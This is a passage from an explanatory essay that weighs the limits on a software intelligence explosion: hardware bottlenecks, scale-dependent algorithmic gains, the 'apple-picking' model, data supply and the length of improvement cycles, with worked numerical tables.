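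Companies could also buy more chips, though the acceleration would then no longer come from software alone. Money, electricity and politics may limit how many they can add. Local opposition helped stop at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Improvements that need bigger computers

Small experiments are less useful if an improvement works well only in large models. In a 2025 study, Hans Gundlach and colleagues looked for such improvements by training older designs with and without particular innovations, then estimating the benefit for frontier-sized models.

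They could account for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. By Tadepalli's breakdown of their results, about 2,700-fold came from changes whose benefits grow with computing power. The most important was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to transformers, the design behind modern language models. The remaining changes together made training only about 2.6 times as efficient, a gain of about 9% a year. Small models still improved by about 50% a year, compared with 150% a year at the frontier, presumably because some of the scale-dependent changes helped them a little.

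Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case, in which capability equals computing power multiplied by either computing power or software quality, whichever is smaller. With 100 units of computing power, raising software quality from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising it further to 1,000 doesn't increase capability until the company gets more chips. If AI research behaved even partly like this, a software intelligence explosion could run out of the hardware needed to use its discoveries.

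Tadepalli's efficiency return depends heavily on how much weight this evidence deserves. He averages four estimates of yearly efficiency gains, and the last column shows the return each would give by itself.

| Basis for the estimate | Yearly efficiency gain | Efficiency return |
|---|---|---|
| Price of running openly available models at a fixed score on science questions, adjusted for cheaper hardware | 3.2 times | 1.36 |
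| Computing power needed to train language models to a fixed standard | 2.7 times | 1.15 |
| Computing power needed for image recognition | 2.5 times | 1.07 |
| Only the gains that don't depend on scale | 1.09 times | 0.10 |

Tadepalli gives half the weight to the first row because his model needs the cost of running AI systems. With equal weights, the average return falls from 1.07 to about 0.92. Leaving out the last row and keeping his other weights in proportion raises it to about 1.26. A judgement about how to combine four studies can therefore move the result across the threshold.

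Cunningham and colleagues also reply to the evidence on scale. Companies may have found algorithms that suit larger computers because they expected to have them. If hardware stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that make the best use of existing chips. This is plausible, but leading companies kept adding hardware throughout the period, so past data can't be used to test it. Frontier companies already have enough computing power to use many improvements that don't help small models, but the next improvement may not suit the chips they have.

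### Using up the easy improvements

Even without a shortage of chips, AI systems might quickly make every improvement they can find and then slow down. Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty described this in 2026 with an "apple-picking" model. In their model, AI labour is abundant but can reach only the apples below a certain height, while people can reach higher ones.

Suppose a training program has 1,000 possible improvements, each worth 0.5%, and human researchers find 50 a year. At that pace, the program gets about 28% more efficient each year. Then suppose an AI system can find the easiest 300 but none of the rest. Enough copies of it might find all 300 in a month, which would make the program about 4.5 times as efficient and would have taken people six years. People would then have to find the next improvement.

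This would be a temporary growth spurt unless the 4.5-fold gain helped developers build a system that could find improvements the first one couldn't. If the next system could find 150 more, it would roughly double efficiency again. Progress could then continue in bursts, but only if each new system could find enough further improvements to make the next burst worthwhile.

Spurts can also end when AI researchers can improve only one of two processes that training needs. In the earlier case, where each process uses half the computing power, making one ten times as efficient cuts the total computing power needed by 45%. Another tenfold improvement in the same process cuts the remainder by 8%, and a third cuts it by less than 1%. An early measurement could therefore show acceleration even when little improvement is left.

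Some improvements to AI software have been one-time gains. Developers removed duplicated text from their training data and found a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, and they can't gain as much by doing either again. But overall progress continued because researchers found other improvements. The steady rise in measured AI ability is evidence that easy gains are not about to run out, although growing research effort and computing power may have hidden a decline in them.

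The reply to the apple-picking model is therefore that reach can keep growing. METR's time horizons support this, but they don't measure whether a system can choose a promising research direction.

### Data and feedback

AI systems also need data to learn from. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most progress in algorithms was really progress in data. Filtering poor text out of a training set, for example, improves a model, but developers can't repeat that gain indefinitely. If Millidge is right, AI researchers may need a growing supply of good data as well as better ideas.

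Machines can produce some of that data themselves. In programming and mathematics, an AI system can attempt a problem, check its answer and learn from the result. AI systems may also be able to design exercises for later systems. Anson Ho and colleagues argued in 2024 that most algorithmic progress lets models get more from the same data, which would make a shortage less likely.

Self-generated practice is less useful where answers are hard to check, and Ord thinks performance might level off there. Important knowledge may also never have been written down, or may exist only in a particular workplace.

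### How short can an improvement cycle get?

Designing, training and testing the next system takes time in every round of self-improvement. Tadepalli's model instead treats improvement as continuous, and in that model a software intelligence explosion always takes technology to infinity in finite time.

Ord shows that if progress comes in separate cycles, a singularity can happen only if the cycles shorten fast enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite time. Capability must also keep rising without limit, but the size of each gain hardly matters.

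The table compares two cases that both start with a capability of 1 and a first cycle of six months. In the first, every cycle takes six months, but the improvements get larger, with capability rising 2-fold, then 4-fold, then 8-fold and so on. In the second, each cycle takes half as long as the last but adds only one unit of capability.

| Cycles completed | Fixed cycles: time passed | Fixed cycles: capability | Halving cycles: time passed | Halving cycles: capability |
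|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 2 | 6 months | 2 |
| 2 | 12 months | 8 | 9 months | 3 |
| 3 | 18 months | 64 | 10.5 months | 4 |
| 4 | 24 months | 1,024 | 11.25 months | 5 |
| 10 | 5 years | 36 quadrillion | 11.99 months | 11 |

After ten cycles, capability has reached 36 quadrillion if every cycle takes the same time, but only 11 if each cycle takes half as long as the one before. With fixed cycles, capability grows superexponentially but is finite at every date, while with halving cycles it becomes infinite at the end of the twelfth month. To get from 11 to a million with halving cycles, AI systems would have to complete almost a million more cycles in less than nine hours.

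Real cycles vary widely in length. A program might rewrite the instructions it gives to an AI model in seconds, but a new large model takes months to train, and a new way of making chips can take decades to develop. Ord expects the quickest cycles to run out of improvements soon if the slower parts stay the same. AI researchers could shorten training and testing, but he thinks it very unlikely that they could cut the time to almost zero.

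A lower limit on cycle time would still allow very fast growth. Suppose each cycle doubles capability, the first takes six months, and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before, until cycles reach a minimum of one month. Capability rises 256-fold in the first 25 months. It then doubles every month, growing about 4,100-fold a year, unless it meets another limit.

If the cycles kept shrinking by 20% with no lower limit, they would total 30 months, and capability would be infinite by then. With the one-month limit, capability at month 30 is about 8,000 times its starting level. The two paths are identical for the first two years, so measurements from that period couldn't show which one a company was on. Ord suggests that regulators could require AI companies to report how long their improvement cycles take, especially for training new models.

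Ord also points out that research could become dangerously fast without superexponential growth. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed then stayed constant, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace.
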